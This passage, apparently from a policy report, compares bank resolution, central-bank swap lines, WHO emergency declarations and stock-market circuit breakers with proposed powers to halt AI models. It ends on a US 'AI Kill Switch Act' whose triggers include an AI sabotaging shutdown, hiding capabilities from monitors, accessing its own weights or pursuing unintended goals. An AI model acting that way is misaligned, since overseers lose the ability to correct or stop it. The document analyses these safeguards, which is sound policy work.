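| 7 June, 6:30 a.m. | The Commission approves it. |

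The Commission took 77 minutes. The Single Resolution Board (2017) announced that the sale protected all depositors and used no public money. Shareholders and holders of certain riskier bonds lost their entire investment.

The authorities could act in one night because they had prepared well in advance. The board had drawn up a plan for the bank in December 2016, although it called for a different method, and Deloitte had two weeks to value the bank before the sale. A commentary on Oxford Law Blogs (2017) assumes that the authorities had also been negotiating informally since well before the final day. The Commission had taken part in the board's meetings and seen earlier drafts, so it had begun reading before 5:13 a.m. An AI authority could copy this by letting the body that approves its orders follow the investigation from the start, but that body might then find it harder to reject a plan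 it had helped to draft.

The member states' governments never voted on the plan for Banco Popular. They vote in the Council, which can object only if the Commission asks it to, and the Commission agreed with the plan. Under the same rule, members of an AI treaty could override a decision only if a separate body asked them to.

Preparation also carried the risk of a leak. On 31 May, Reuters reported that an official had warned of a possible wind-down. The board disputed the story the same day, but the European Central Bank later singled out the deposits lost after the report. If news leaked that an AI authority was investigating a model, the developer's customers might leave before anyone had shown the model was dangerous.

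About 100 lawsuits followed. In June 2022, five years after the sale, the General Court rejected five test cases (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Press Release No 90/22*, 2022). The judges accepted that hearing the shareholders first would have undermined a fast and effective response. They also accepted Deloitte's rough valuation, which ranged from minus €8.2 billion to plus €1.3 billion, with a best estimate of minus €2 billion.

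On delegation, the judges reasoned that the Single Resolution Board had no independent power because its plan needed the approval of the Commission or the Council. In *Case C-791/23 P* (2025), which concerned a Russian bank's subsidiary, the highest EU court went further and treated the board's plan as a preparatory step that nobody can challenge in court, so a lawsuit has to target the Commission's approval. But the court also confirmed, as the board noted, that the board can leave a failing bank to ordinary insolvency without anyone's approval. An AI authority's decision not to stop a model could also do great harm, and a treaty's drafters might want someone to review that decision too.

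### Swap lines and the Chiang Mai fund

Many foreign banks borrow in dollars, which their own central banks cannot create. Through a swap line, the Fed gives a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for that bank's currency, and the two later reverse the exchange at the same rate, with interest. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to banks in its country and bears the loss if they don't repay.

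The Fed opened its first two crisis swap lines in December 2007, with the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank. By the end of October 2008 it had fourteen, and the amount outstanding peaked at about $580 billion that December. In March 2020 it already had permanent lines with five central banks. On 19 March it added lines with nine more, offering $60 billion each to six, including Brazil's and South Korea's, and $30 billion each to Denmark's, Norway's and New Zealand's.

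The Fed's own committee chose its swap-line partners, mainly rich countries and large financial centres. Iceland and Indonesia asked for swap lines in 2008 and did not get them. They had no vote and nowhere to appeal, just as foreign hospitals had no say when the US government cut off Fable 5 in June 2026.

East Asian countries wanted an alternative that they controlled. According to Han (2023), in *The CMI and CMIM*, policymakers there believed an effective regional scheme could have averted the 1997 Asian financial crisis or contained it sooner. In 2000 these countries founded the Chiang Mai Initiative, which began as a set of agreements between pairs of countries. In 2010 China, Japan, South Korea and ten Southeast Asian countries turned it into a single agreement with collective decisions. It is now worth $240 billion on paper, and China, Japan and South Korea provide 80% of that, according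 to the New Bagehot Project's *Swap Lines*.

No country had ever drawn on the fund by May 2026. That month, in *ASEAN's elusive search for Financial Safety*, Chandrasekhar and Ghosh mainly blamed the fund's link to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty on strict conditions. A member can draw only 40% of its maximum without an IMF programme. Thailand's maximum is about $22.8 billion, so it could draw about $9.1 billion without one. A country that needed more would have to go to the IMF anyway, and could ask it for the whole sum.

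East Asia Forum's *East Asia's precautionary financing fix* (2022) points to another reason the regional fund has gone unused, which is that likely lenders and likely borrowers disagree over the terms. VoxEU notes that the IMF's procedures are clear and quick, while nobody knows how the fund's would work in a crisis. Members have also only promised the money, and each keeps its share until another asks for help. Some of the disuse may reflect a lack of need, since most members built up large reserves after 1997. But when South Korea ran short of dollars in 2008, it used a $30 billion swap line from the Fed.

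The members are still trying to improve the fund. In May 2025 they endorsed a faster facility for urgent needs, but it took effect only on 11 November 2026, after all 13 had completed their procedures (The Korea Herald, *Revised regional currency swap arrangement takes effect*, 2026). They are also considering paying the money in beforehand. Chandrasekhar and Ghosh report that by May 2026 the members had agreed that an independent body should hold it, but not on how that body would make decisions. AMRO, the fund's research office, says members are also divided over the IMF link. Some want to loosen it further, while others doubt that the region can replace the IMF.

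This should worry supporters of shared decision rights. The Chiang Mai members have votes, written rules and decades of meetings, yet in an emergency they have turned to the Fed or to individual partners instead. The European case shows that many states can delegate effectively, but those states already had a common court, a common executive and laws that bound the banks. An AI treaty among countries without such institutions might end up closer to the Chiang Mai fund, with its members depending on the United States in an emergency.

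### Why emergency lending works

The Fed can credit a bank's account with new dollars on the day it decides to, without needing any other government or company to cooperate. The Chiang Mai fund, however, has to collect money from its members, which is a large part of the reason for wanting them to pay in beforehand.

Borrowers also want the central bank's help. AIG's directors disliked the Fed's loan terms but accepted them within hours because the alternative was bankruptcy. A developer that receives a stop order has an incentive to resist, because obeying costs it money.

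Finally, an authority can more safely act on incomplete evidence when it can correct its mistakes later, and the lender can often recover its losses. The government made a profit on AIG. When it protected the large depositors of the two banks that failed in March 2023, it charged other banks for the cost, initially estimated at about $16 billion.

These advantages weaken once an authority takes property instead of lending money. In the Banco Popular case, EU law required an independent valuer to check afterwards whether investors would have done better in ordinary insolvency. Deloitte took a year to deliver this valuation, and the Single Resolution Board decided in 2020 that it owed the investors nothing. The board reported that the General Court upheld this decision.

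### Moral hazard and unelected power

Critics of emergency lending worry about moral hazard, because a bank that expects a rescue may hold less cash and make riskier loans. Bagehot's rule is meant to limit this by having the central bank charge a high rate and refuse bad collateral. The historical record gives the rule some support, since Bignon and colleagues found that the Bank of England reduced its exposure to defaults as it lent more freely. But good rules are not enough if politicians want to rescue a favoured firm. In *History as an antidote to misunderstandings about the lender of last resort*, Calomiris (2016) calls it a common mistake to think that designing a lender of last resort requires economics but no politics.

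AI developers would have less reason than banks to rely on an emergency authority, because it would shut down their models instead of rescuing their companies. Moral hazard is more likely among governments. A country that expects an international office to watch for dangerous agents may spend less on its own monitoring, and if every country does this, the office will learn of dangers late.

The other main objection is that nobody elected the officials. Four governors approved the Bear Stearns loan in March 2008, and voters could not remove any of them. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, takes this objection seriously in *Unelected Power* (2018). Tucker argues that a democracy should give a policy to an independent agency only under certain conditions:

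- The legislature can state the goal clearly enough to check whether the agency meets it.
- The public broadly agrees on the goal.
- Politicians would find it hard to stick to the policy themselves.
- The agency's tools can be expected to work, and experts outside it can judge its performance.
- The agency does not have to make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

Price stability meets these conditions fairly well. Most people want low inflation, and politicians are tempted to allow more of it before an election. Emergency lending is a harder case, because money from the AIG loan also went to the insurer's trading partners, including some of the world's largest banks. Tucker would therefore forbid central banks to lend to firms that are fundamentally insolvent. He also wants the law to specify in advance what happens when an emergency requires powers the agency lacks,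 so that officials go back to elected politicians instead of stretching their mandate.

### Applying the conditions to an AI model

Some of what makes emergency lending fast and acceptable would carry over to stopping an AI model, but much would not. The table covers Tucker's conditions and central banks' practical advantages.

| Condition | Does it hold for stopping an AI model? |
|---|---|
| Clear and agreed goal | For some cases. Most states would want to stop an agent that is breaking into hospitals, but they disagree about how much risk an unreleased model may pose. |
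| Politicians cannot bind themselves | Yes. A government that hosts a leading developer will be tempted to protect it. |
| Tools that work | Only if the model runs on computers whose owner obeys. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. |
| Outside experts | Partly. Experts exist, but many work for the developers, who also hold much of the evidence. |
| No major choices about winners and losers | No, if an order singles out one company or country. |
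| Holder owns the means | Usually not. Companies own the models and the data centres. |
| Narrow mandate | Yes, if the members write one, such as a 72-hour pause. |
| Recoverable losses | Partly. A pause is reversible and the members could compensate the developer, but not a patient harmed by a hospital's loss of service. |

Members could improve the last of these by setting up a compensation fund. Suppose a developer earns $40 million a day from a model. A mistaken 72-hour pause would cost it $120 million, which 100 states could cover with $1.2 million each. The authority could then act on weaker evidence without ruining the developer, and members would have a financial reason to appoint careful officials. The fund would work best if states paid in advance, because promises to pay may be worth little, as the Chiang Mai members have shown.

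The authority's lack of means to act directly is harder to fix. The WHO, similarly, can declare an emergency but cannot force states to act. An AI treaty could require cloud companies to build and regularly test a switch that lets the authority suspend a model itself. The authority would then be more like the Fed, which can lend without anyone's cooperation. But the switch would also give a few officials direct control over computers that hospitals and banks depend on, so the treaty's members might prefer one that works only when the authority and a second office use it together.

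## How the WHO's emergency declarations have worked

In May 2026 the Director-General of the WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency over Ebola two days after a laboratory confirmed the outbreak. By 2 December the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths, according to the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the virus was still spreading. Unlike a central bank, which can create the money it lends, the Director-General depends on governments, clinics and donors to act on a declaration.

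### From a local report to a global alarm

The Director-General's power comes from the International Health Regulations, binding rules that the WHO's member states rewrote in 2005 after the SARS outbreak. Nearly every country is a party to them. A declaration normally takes six steps:

1. A government that learns of an unusual health event has 48 hours to assess it. It has to decide whether the event is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions.
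2. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of influenza, always require a notification. The WHO can also ask a government about reports from other sources, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.
3. The Director-General considers whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). It has to be extraordinary, put other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response.
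4. Under Article 12, the Director-General consults the state where the event is happening. If they agree that it is an emergency, the Director-General can declare one and ask an Emergency Committee what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee has to give its view first.
5. The Emergency Committee consists of outside experts whom the Director-General picks from a standing roster. It advises, and the Director-General makes the final decision.
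6. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers before they leave an affected country. These don't bind governments, and they expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

The affected state can therefore slow a declaration but cannot veto it. An AI treaty could copy this by giving a developer's home government a fixed number of hours to comment before an order takes effect. The WHO's members have less control once a declaration has been made. They elect the Director-General, but the regulations give their assembly no procedure for cancelling a declaration.

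Since 19 September 2025 the Director-General has also been able to declare a "pandemic emergency", which is the highest level of alarm. A PHEIC qualifies if an infectious disease meets four further conditions:

- It is spreading widely in several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds what their health systems can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
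- It requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The new level sends a stronger signal but doesn't let the Director-General compel anyone. Even so, states took three years and eight months to put it in place. The United States submitted the first proposals for changing the regulations in January 2022, other countries added hundreds more, and the World Health Assembly adopted a package on 1 June 2024. Members then had time to opt out before it took effect. The talks began during a pandemic that had already killed millions, so a lack of urgency can hardly explain the delay.

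This is good evidence for writing emergency rules before a crisis, but it also shows how slowly members might correct a bad rule. ChatGPT did not exist when the talks began, so an AI mandate that took as long to amend could be several generations of models out of date by the time it was changed.

### How long the declarations took

The table counts from the day on which the WHO received or published a first report of the outbreak.

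| Emergency | First report | Declaration | Days | Known cases at the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 1,711, including suspected cases |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | About 7,800 confirmed |
| Mpox in Central Africa | 23 November 2023 | 14 August 2024 | 265 | Over 15,600 in the DRC that year |
| Ebola Bundibugyo | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | 10 confirmed and 246 suspected |

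How long the mpox declaration took depends heavily on when the count starts. The disease had circulated in the DRC for decades, and the November 2023 report described a growing outbreak there. A new strain reached four neighbouring countries in July 2024, and Tedros declared an emergency about a month later.

In 2014 the WHO had the power to declare the Ebola outbreak an international emergency but was reluctant to use it. Internal documents that the Associated Press obtained the following year show that in June officials worried that the affected countries might see a declaration as a hostile act. The WHO waited two more months before making one. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, a group of outside experts appointed by the WHO, later criticised the delay.

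Experts can hesitate too. During another Ebola outbreak, in the eastern DRC, the Emergency Committee advised against a declaration three times before recommending one on 17 July 2019, almost a year after the government had announced the outbreak. After the third meeting, the acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said there was nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. Members feared other countries would respond by closing borders and cutting off flights.

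The committee met about COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split roughly in half. Some members thought it was too early to declare an emergency because few cases had appeared outside China. Tedros held off and called the committee back on 30 January, when it supported a declaration. Confirmed cases had risen from 581 to about 7,800 in that week, partly because of wider testing. Several members had also disliked having to choose between a full emergency and nothing, and the committee suggested an intermediate level of alert. The 2025 reform instead added a level above the existing one.

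Tedros later became more willing to act without the committee's support. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox even though members opposed it nine to six. In 2026 he declared one without waiting for the committee to meet. Much of the gain in speed therefore seems to have come from Tedros himself, and a more cautious successor could be slower under the same rules.

### Ebola in 2026

The first known suspected case was a health worker who fell ill on 24 April 2026 and died in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province. On 5 May the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the same province, where four health workers had died within four days. According to the WHO (2026), the laboratory in Bunia tested 20 samples for the most common type of Ebola and did not find it. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the rarer Bundibugyo virus on 15 May.

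Local officials had taken the negative results to mean that the illness was not Ebola, according to the Associated Press's *Congo reports sharp rise in Ebola cases* (2026). Only two laboratories in the country could detect the Bundibugyo virus, one in Kinshasa, more than 1,000 kilometres from Bunia, and the other in rebel-controlled Goma. "Our surveillance system didn't work," said Jean-Jacques Muyembe, a virologist at the national laboratory, who thought Bunia should have sent its samples on sooner.

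Tedros consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda and declared a PHEIC early on Sunday 17 May. The WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the grounds for the declaration. Eight of the first 13 samples tested in Kinshasa were positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the confirmed case count. Two travellers from the DRC with no apparent link to each other had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, within 24 hours. There was also no approved vaccine or treatment for the virus.

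Tedros was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening the committee. He told reporters on 20 May that he had judged it urgent to act (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him that this was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency. His decision saved two days if the committee would have met on the same date anyway.

The next table shows the outbreak in the DRC. The early figures come from a WHO (2026) briefing and the later ones from its outbreak notices of August, November and December.

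| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | 344 | 60 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

Cases doubled about every three weeks from early June to late August, then took about three months to double between late August and early December. The early rate may overstate how fast the virus was spreading, because laboratories were catching up with infections they had missed. But if the virus did spread that fast in May, a two-day delay would have meant about 7% more cases, while the three weeks between the first known illness and its identification would have doubled the number of cases.

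By 22 August, the Bundibugyo outbreak was already the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record by confirmed cases, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), a review from ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists. In November, the WHO called rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Early that month, rebels attacked the town of Cantine-Aloya, killed 66 people and burned down three health facilities. Cullinan (2026), in *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response*, reports that three Ebola patients and 1,000 people who had been in contact with the disease fled. Health workers aim to check on 95% of these contacts, but reached only 79% to 84% each week that autumn.

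More money would not have solved all of this. The International Organization for Migration was almost $60 million short for screening and other work, but the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained that funds already raised were not reaching front-line workers, patients and communities. Its president, Javid Abdelmoneim, said that many responders had "empty hands and empty pockets". *DRC's Ebola Outbreak* (Cullinan, 2026) found that four months into the outbreak, nobody could say for sure how many agencies were responding or how many people they employed.

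Uganda had a very different result under the same declaration. It had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, and health officials declared its outbreak over on 27 August, according to Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026). Fifteen of the patients caught the virus in the DRC. The WHO credited early detection, isolation and contact tracing. Uganda had fewer cases to contain and no war in the affected areas, so the comparison is not a fair test of the two governments, but it suggests that what happened after the declaration mattered more than how quickly it came.

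The DRC needed 21 days from the first known illness to identify the virus, and Tedros then needed two days to decide. The response was still under way on 2 December, 199 days after the declaration. His decision took about 1% of the time that had passed, so a faster one would have made almost no difference. A test in Bunia for the right virus might have made a large difference.

Two days might matter much more with AI, because a harmful agent could spread far faster than Ebola. But an authority would still need investigators who could recognise an unfamiliar agent and engineers who could reach the computers it was running on.

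### Travel bans against the WHO's advice

Travel restrictions are probably the best test of whether states follow the WHO's recommendations, because the WHO usually advises against them and anyone can see when a government imposes them. The regulations allow a government to go further than the WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds. If the measure significantly interferes with travel or trade, the government must give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can ask the government to reconsider but cannot punish it.

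In *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (2017), Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare found that 58 of 196 countries, or about 30%, had exceeded or disregarded the WHO's advice, most of them by refusing entry to foreigners who had recently been in the worst-affected countries. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel estimated that nearly a quarter of member states had done so. During the COVID-19 outbreak, 38 countries had told the WHO by 27 February 2020 about measures that significantly interfered with travel, although the WHO had advised against restrictions four weeks earlier.

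Most states did not ban travellers from West Africa in 2014, but this doesn't mean that they were obeying the WHO. A country with few visitors from the region had little reason to impose a ban.

A declaration may even provoke the bans it advises against, as the political scientist Catherine Worsnop argues about the 2014 Ebola declaration in *Provoking Barriers* (2017). The order of events in 2026 fits her argument. In his declaration of 17 May, Tedros said that no country should close its borders or restrict travel. The next day the United States announced restrictions on visitors from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan (*U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads*, Scientific American, 2026). Jordan suspended entry from the DRC and Uganda on 19 May, and the Bahamas later barred residents of all three countries for 30 days (*Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola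 risk rises*, Polity, 2026). But these governments might have acted on news of the outbreak alone, so the timing is only weak evidence that the declaration caused the bans.

The United States had left the WHO by then, but Jordan, the Bahamas and Canada were still members. Uganda, another member, closed its border with the DRC. PBS's *Uganda closes its border with Congo* notes that the border is several hundred miles long and many footpaths cross it away from the official posts. The WHO objects that closures push people onto such routes, where nobody screens them.

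European governments mostly kept to the WHO's position. On 22 May an EU health committee said that screening passengers arriving from the DRC and Uganda was unnecessary. The Straits Times' *US urges Ebola travel bans amid World Cup* (2026) reports that on 9 June the US government urged Europeans to restrict travel before the football World Cup. A European Commission spokesperson replied that there was no evidence that more border measures were needed, according to Polity.

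Governments that ignore the WHO's advice are sometimes right. In *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020), Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues used a model of the epidemic to estimate that closing Wuhan delayed the spread within mainland China by only three to five days, but cut the number of cases reaching other countries by almost 80% until mid-February. They also found that even a 90% reduction in travel to and from China would do little unless countries reduced transmission at home. A ban could therefore delay the spread of a disease, but the delay helped only governments that used it to prepare. Tedros's 2026 statement that border closures "have no basis in science" is too sweeping if it covers every disease.

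The bans also give countries a reason not to be honest about outbreaks. Tedros warned on 30 May that they could discourage open reporting, according to Anadolu Agency's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026). Uganda had confirmed its first case on the day it identified the virus, and travel bans then cut it off. Diana Atwine, the top official in its health ministry, said that blanket restrictions "undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly", according to The Standard's *Uganda slams unfair Ebola air travel restrictions*.

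Governments that ignore the WHO's advice can therefore slow the next response. A government that expects a ban has a reason to report late, and experts who expect bans have a reason to put off a declaration, as in 2019. An AI authority could face the same difficulty. If it advised a 72-hour pause for one model and governments responded by banning everything the developer sold, other developers would hesitate to report a dangerous agent, and the authority would hesitate to announce one.

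### The alarm of January 2020

COVID-19 is the strongest evidence that a prompt declaration is not enough. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark led at the request of WHO members, examined the case in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021). The panel thought the WHO could have declared an emergency at the first committee meeting, about a week earlier than it did. But it was at least as critical of what governments did next. It called February 2020 "a lost month" because most countries waited to see what would happen instead of testing, tracing contacts and buying equipment.

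Many governments reacted strongly only after 11 March, when Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic. This was 41 days after the WHO's formal emergency declaration, and by then the WHO had counted more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. The word "pandemic" had no legal effect under the regulations at that time.

Tedros has argued that the WHO did its job. In April 2020 he pointed out that there had been fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China when he declared the emergency. He said the world should have listened then, and that the WHO had no mandate to force countries to take its advice. On this view, a declaration is useful because it gives every government the same warning at the same time, including governments without their own intelligence services or disease experts. A government that wants to act can also point to the declaration when its public or finance ministry resists.

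A declaration can set off plans that other organisations have prepared. On 17 May 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) started the countdown for its 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of an emergency (IPPS, *Day Zero*, 2026). Three days later Tedros said that he had released another $3.4 million from the WHO's contingency fund, bringing the total to $3.9 million. The money came quickly, but it was less than a third of the $13 million that the US government had promised by then.

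The WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) sets out separate temporary recommendations for the two affected countries, their neighbours and all other countries. Neighbours should investigate any suspected case or cluster of unexplained deaths within 24 hours, and all states should report every three months on how they are carrying out the recommendations. These reports could show members where the response is failing, although a government can send a poor report without penalty.

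It is much harder to show that the declaration itself changed what governments did. Uganda's response cannot clearly be credited to it, because the country had confirmed its first case two days earlier and was already screening at its borders and quarantining contacts. Tedros thanked President Museveni for postponing the Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people. In the WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the committee later praised Uganda's "rapid control" of the disease. But Uganda had every reason to act with or without a declaration, and a declaration could not have enabled the DRC to stop the fighting in Ituri.

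An alarm is probably most useful to people who want to act and only lack information. That might be the situation in some AI emergencies. If an agent were exploiting a flaw in hospital software, hospitals everywhere would want to know, and warning them all within an hour could prevent a great deal of harm. An alarm would do much less about a developer that refused to switch off a profitable model, or a government protecting it.

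### The US withdrawal and the refused rules

Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, citing its handling of COVID-19 and the size of US contributions. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States had been the WHO's largest funder, and members cut the organisation's planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

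When Ebola reappeared in May, the health policy researcher Matthew Kavanagh said that the withdrawal and cuts in US foreign aid had weakened "the exact surveillance system meant to catch these viruses early". The US State Department rejected the criticism and said that it had responded immediately. The known failure was that the Bunia laboratory used a test that could not detect the virus. Kavanagh's explanation is plausible, but more evidence is needed to show that US money would have put the right test there.

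The United States also rejected the amendments to the regulations, which it had been the first to propose. Amendments bind every party that doesn't refuse them within a fixed period, which makes adoption much easier than under a treaty that each parliament has to ratify. The US government refused on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the changes threatened American sovereignty. Italy and Israel also refused. The older version still applies to states that refused, so the parties no longer share one set of rules.

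The US refusal of the amended regulations suggests that powerful states may not accept an authority just because it cannot give them orders. The US government saw the regulations as a threat to its sovereignty, even though they still leave border closures, lockdowns and vaccination to national governments. The US departure from the WHO also shows that when a body decides by majority, a member that cannot outvote the others can still leave and take its funding with it.

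### Twelve years of emergency over polio

On 5 May 2014 Margaret Chan, then the WHO's Director-General, declared the international spread of polio a PHEIC. Pakistan, Syria and Cameroon had exported the virus to other countries, and its spread threatened decades of work to eradicate the disease. The committee was supposed to reassess the situation every three months. It held its 45th meeting in May 2026, after which the Director-General extended the recommendations again, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*.

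The expiry date did force regular reviews. The committee met forty-five times in twelve years, or about once every 3.2 months, which was close to its timetable. Each time, experts had to look at new evidence and the Director-General had to make another decision, which was always to continue.

The rules have two gaps. First, the three-month limit applies only to the recommendations, and the emergency itself stays in force until the Director-General ends it. Second, Article 15 says that temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after a declaration, but the WHO has kept extending them past that limit, which for polio fell in May 2015. No member state can simply cancel the recommendations, and governments that dislike one can ignore it, so they have little reason to challenge its extension.

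Most other emergencies have ended:

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Length in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | August 2010 | 16 |
| Polio | May 2014 | Still in force | Over 150 |
| Ebola in West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 | 20 |
| Zika | February 2016 | November 2016 | 10 |
| Ebola in the eastern DRC | July 2019 | June 2020 | 11 |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 | 39 |
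| Mpox, first emergency | July 2022 | May 2023 | 10 |
| Mpox, second emergency | August 2024 | September 2025 | 13 |
| Ebola Bundibugyo | May 2026 | Still in force | Over 6 |

This is a better record than that of US presidents, although in both systems the person who declares an emergency also decides whether to continue it. The reason may be that an emergency gives the Director-General very little extra power, so the Director-General loses less by ending one. If so, an AI authority that could shut down models would be more tempted to continue an emergency than the WHO has been.

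The polio emergency is also easier to defend than its length suggests. Wild polio cases fell from 359 in 2014 to 6 in 2021, then rose to 99 in 2024. If the emergency had ended automatically in 2021, it would have ended just before the disease returned. Under the emergency, the WHO recommends that affected countries vaccinate travellers before they leave, which costs little compared with an epidemic.

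After twelve years, the polio emergency no longer signals that something unusual is happening. The committee has acknowledged concerns about its length and has discussed replacing it with standing recommendations, which the regulations provide for continuing health risks. Tedros issued standing recommendations for COVID-19 in August 2023, three months after that emergency ended, to keep some of the advice in place. He could do the same for polio, but the rules don't require it. Under Ackerman's rising majorities, each extension would have needed more support than the last, until the threshold reached 80% of the members. The WHO's 45th review of the polio emergency needed no more support than its first, and the states that wrote the rules had no vote on it.

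## Whether an AI emergency can be defined in advance

The states that wrote the International Health Regulations described an emergency in broad terms and let the Director-General judge whether an outbreak fits the description. The authors of an AI mandate could copy this or choose a narrower trigger. They have three main options:

- A measured threshold: the emergency begins when a number passes a limit, such as 1,000 infected computers.
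- A listed event: the emergency begins when something on a list happens, such as an agent resisting an order to shut down.
- An official's judgement: the emergency begins when the person in charge concludes that the danger is serious enough.

A threshold leaves little to argue about, but only if it measures the right thing. A list covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw. An official's judgement can cover any danger, but the official may exaggerate the danger.

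Between July and December 2026, members of the US Congress put forward four bills that would let the government stop a dangerous model. None of them is law. The bills mix the three kinds of trigger, and it is often hard to tell which conditions are fixed by a list and which are left to an official's judgement.

### Automatic halts on stock markets

Stock exchanges have used measured thresholds for decades. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt all trading when prices fall steeply. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

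The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020:

| Date | Start of the halt | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., as the market opened | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

Nobody had to decide to halt trading, so there was no delay and no suspicion of favouritism. Trading resumed after each halt, and the index never reached the 13% limit. But on three of the four days, the index closed lower than it was when trading stopped. The halts worked as designed, but that doesn't prove they reduced losses.

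China's regulators introduced a similar rule on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index hit both limits, reaching the second within minutes of the restart. On 7 January the market closed for the day less than half an hour after it opened. The regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

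The two limits were probably too close together. Once trading had stopped at 5%, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day, so they rushed to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the United States, the first two limits are six points apart.

A published threshold for AI could also lead people to stay just below it. Suppose cloud companies had to cut off any agent that spread to 1,000 computers. Someone using an agent for an attack could hold it at 900 until they were ready to infect many thousands at once. A developer could similarly keep a training run just under a limit on computing power.

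A threshold can also fail to trigger during the event it was meant for. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest point and regained much of that within half an hour. The fall never reached the 10% then required for a halt, and regulators later lowered the first limit to 7%. Those regulators at least knew what to measure, whereas an AI authority has no equivalent of a share index. Computing power measures the size of a training run, not how dangerous the model is, and a capable model may behave differently in a test than outside it.

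### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Lieu said the country needed it to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill relies mainly on a list. The Secretary of Homeland Security could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means one of four things:

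1. An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

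Only the second item sets a minimum amount of harm. The fourth is so broad that it almost leaves the matter to the Secretary's judgement. The bill gives examples, such as a system that gains access to its own weights without permission, but doesn't limit the definition to them. An office agent that reorganised a company's files against instructions might qualify. The main safeguard is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

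The words "has occurred" are a stricter limit. If a model seemed likely to sabotage its shutdown tomorrow, the Secretary would have to wait until it did. The bill calls for the Secretary to consider requiring companies to prepare a graduated response to a credible risk. A company might first slow a model down, then disable a capability, then suspend it. But the government could not use the emergency power to make the company take any of those steps before an incident.

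Nothing that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" counts as a covered incident. Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its flaws. The exemption makes sense because testers often try to provoke deception and resistance, and a company that risked a shutdown whenever they succeeded would have a reason to test less. But it is hard to decide when a test that goes wrong should no longer qualify for the exemption.

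An order would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to petition the same Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, so a mistaken order would at least be reversible.

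### The FRONTIER Act

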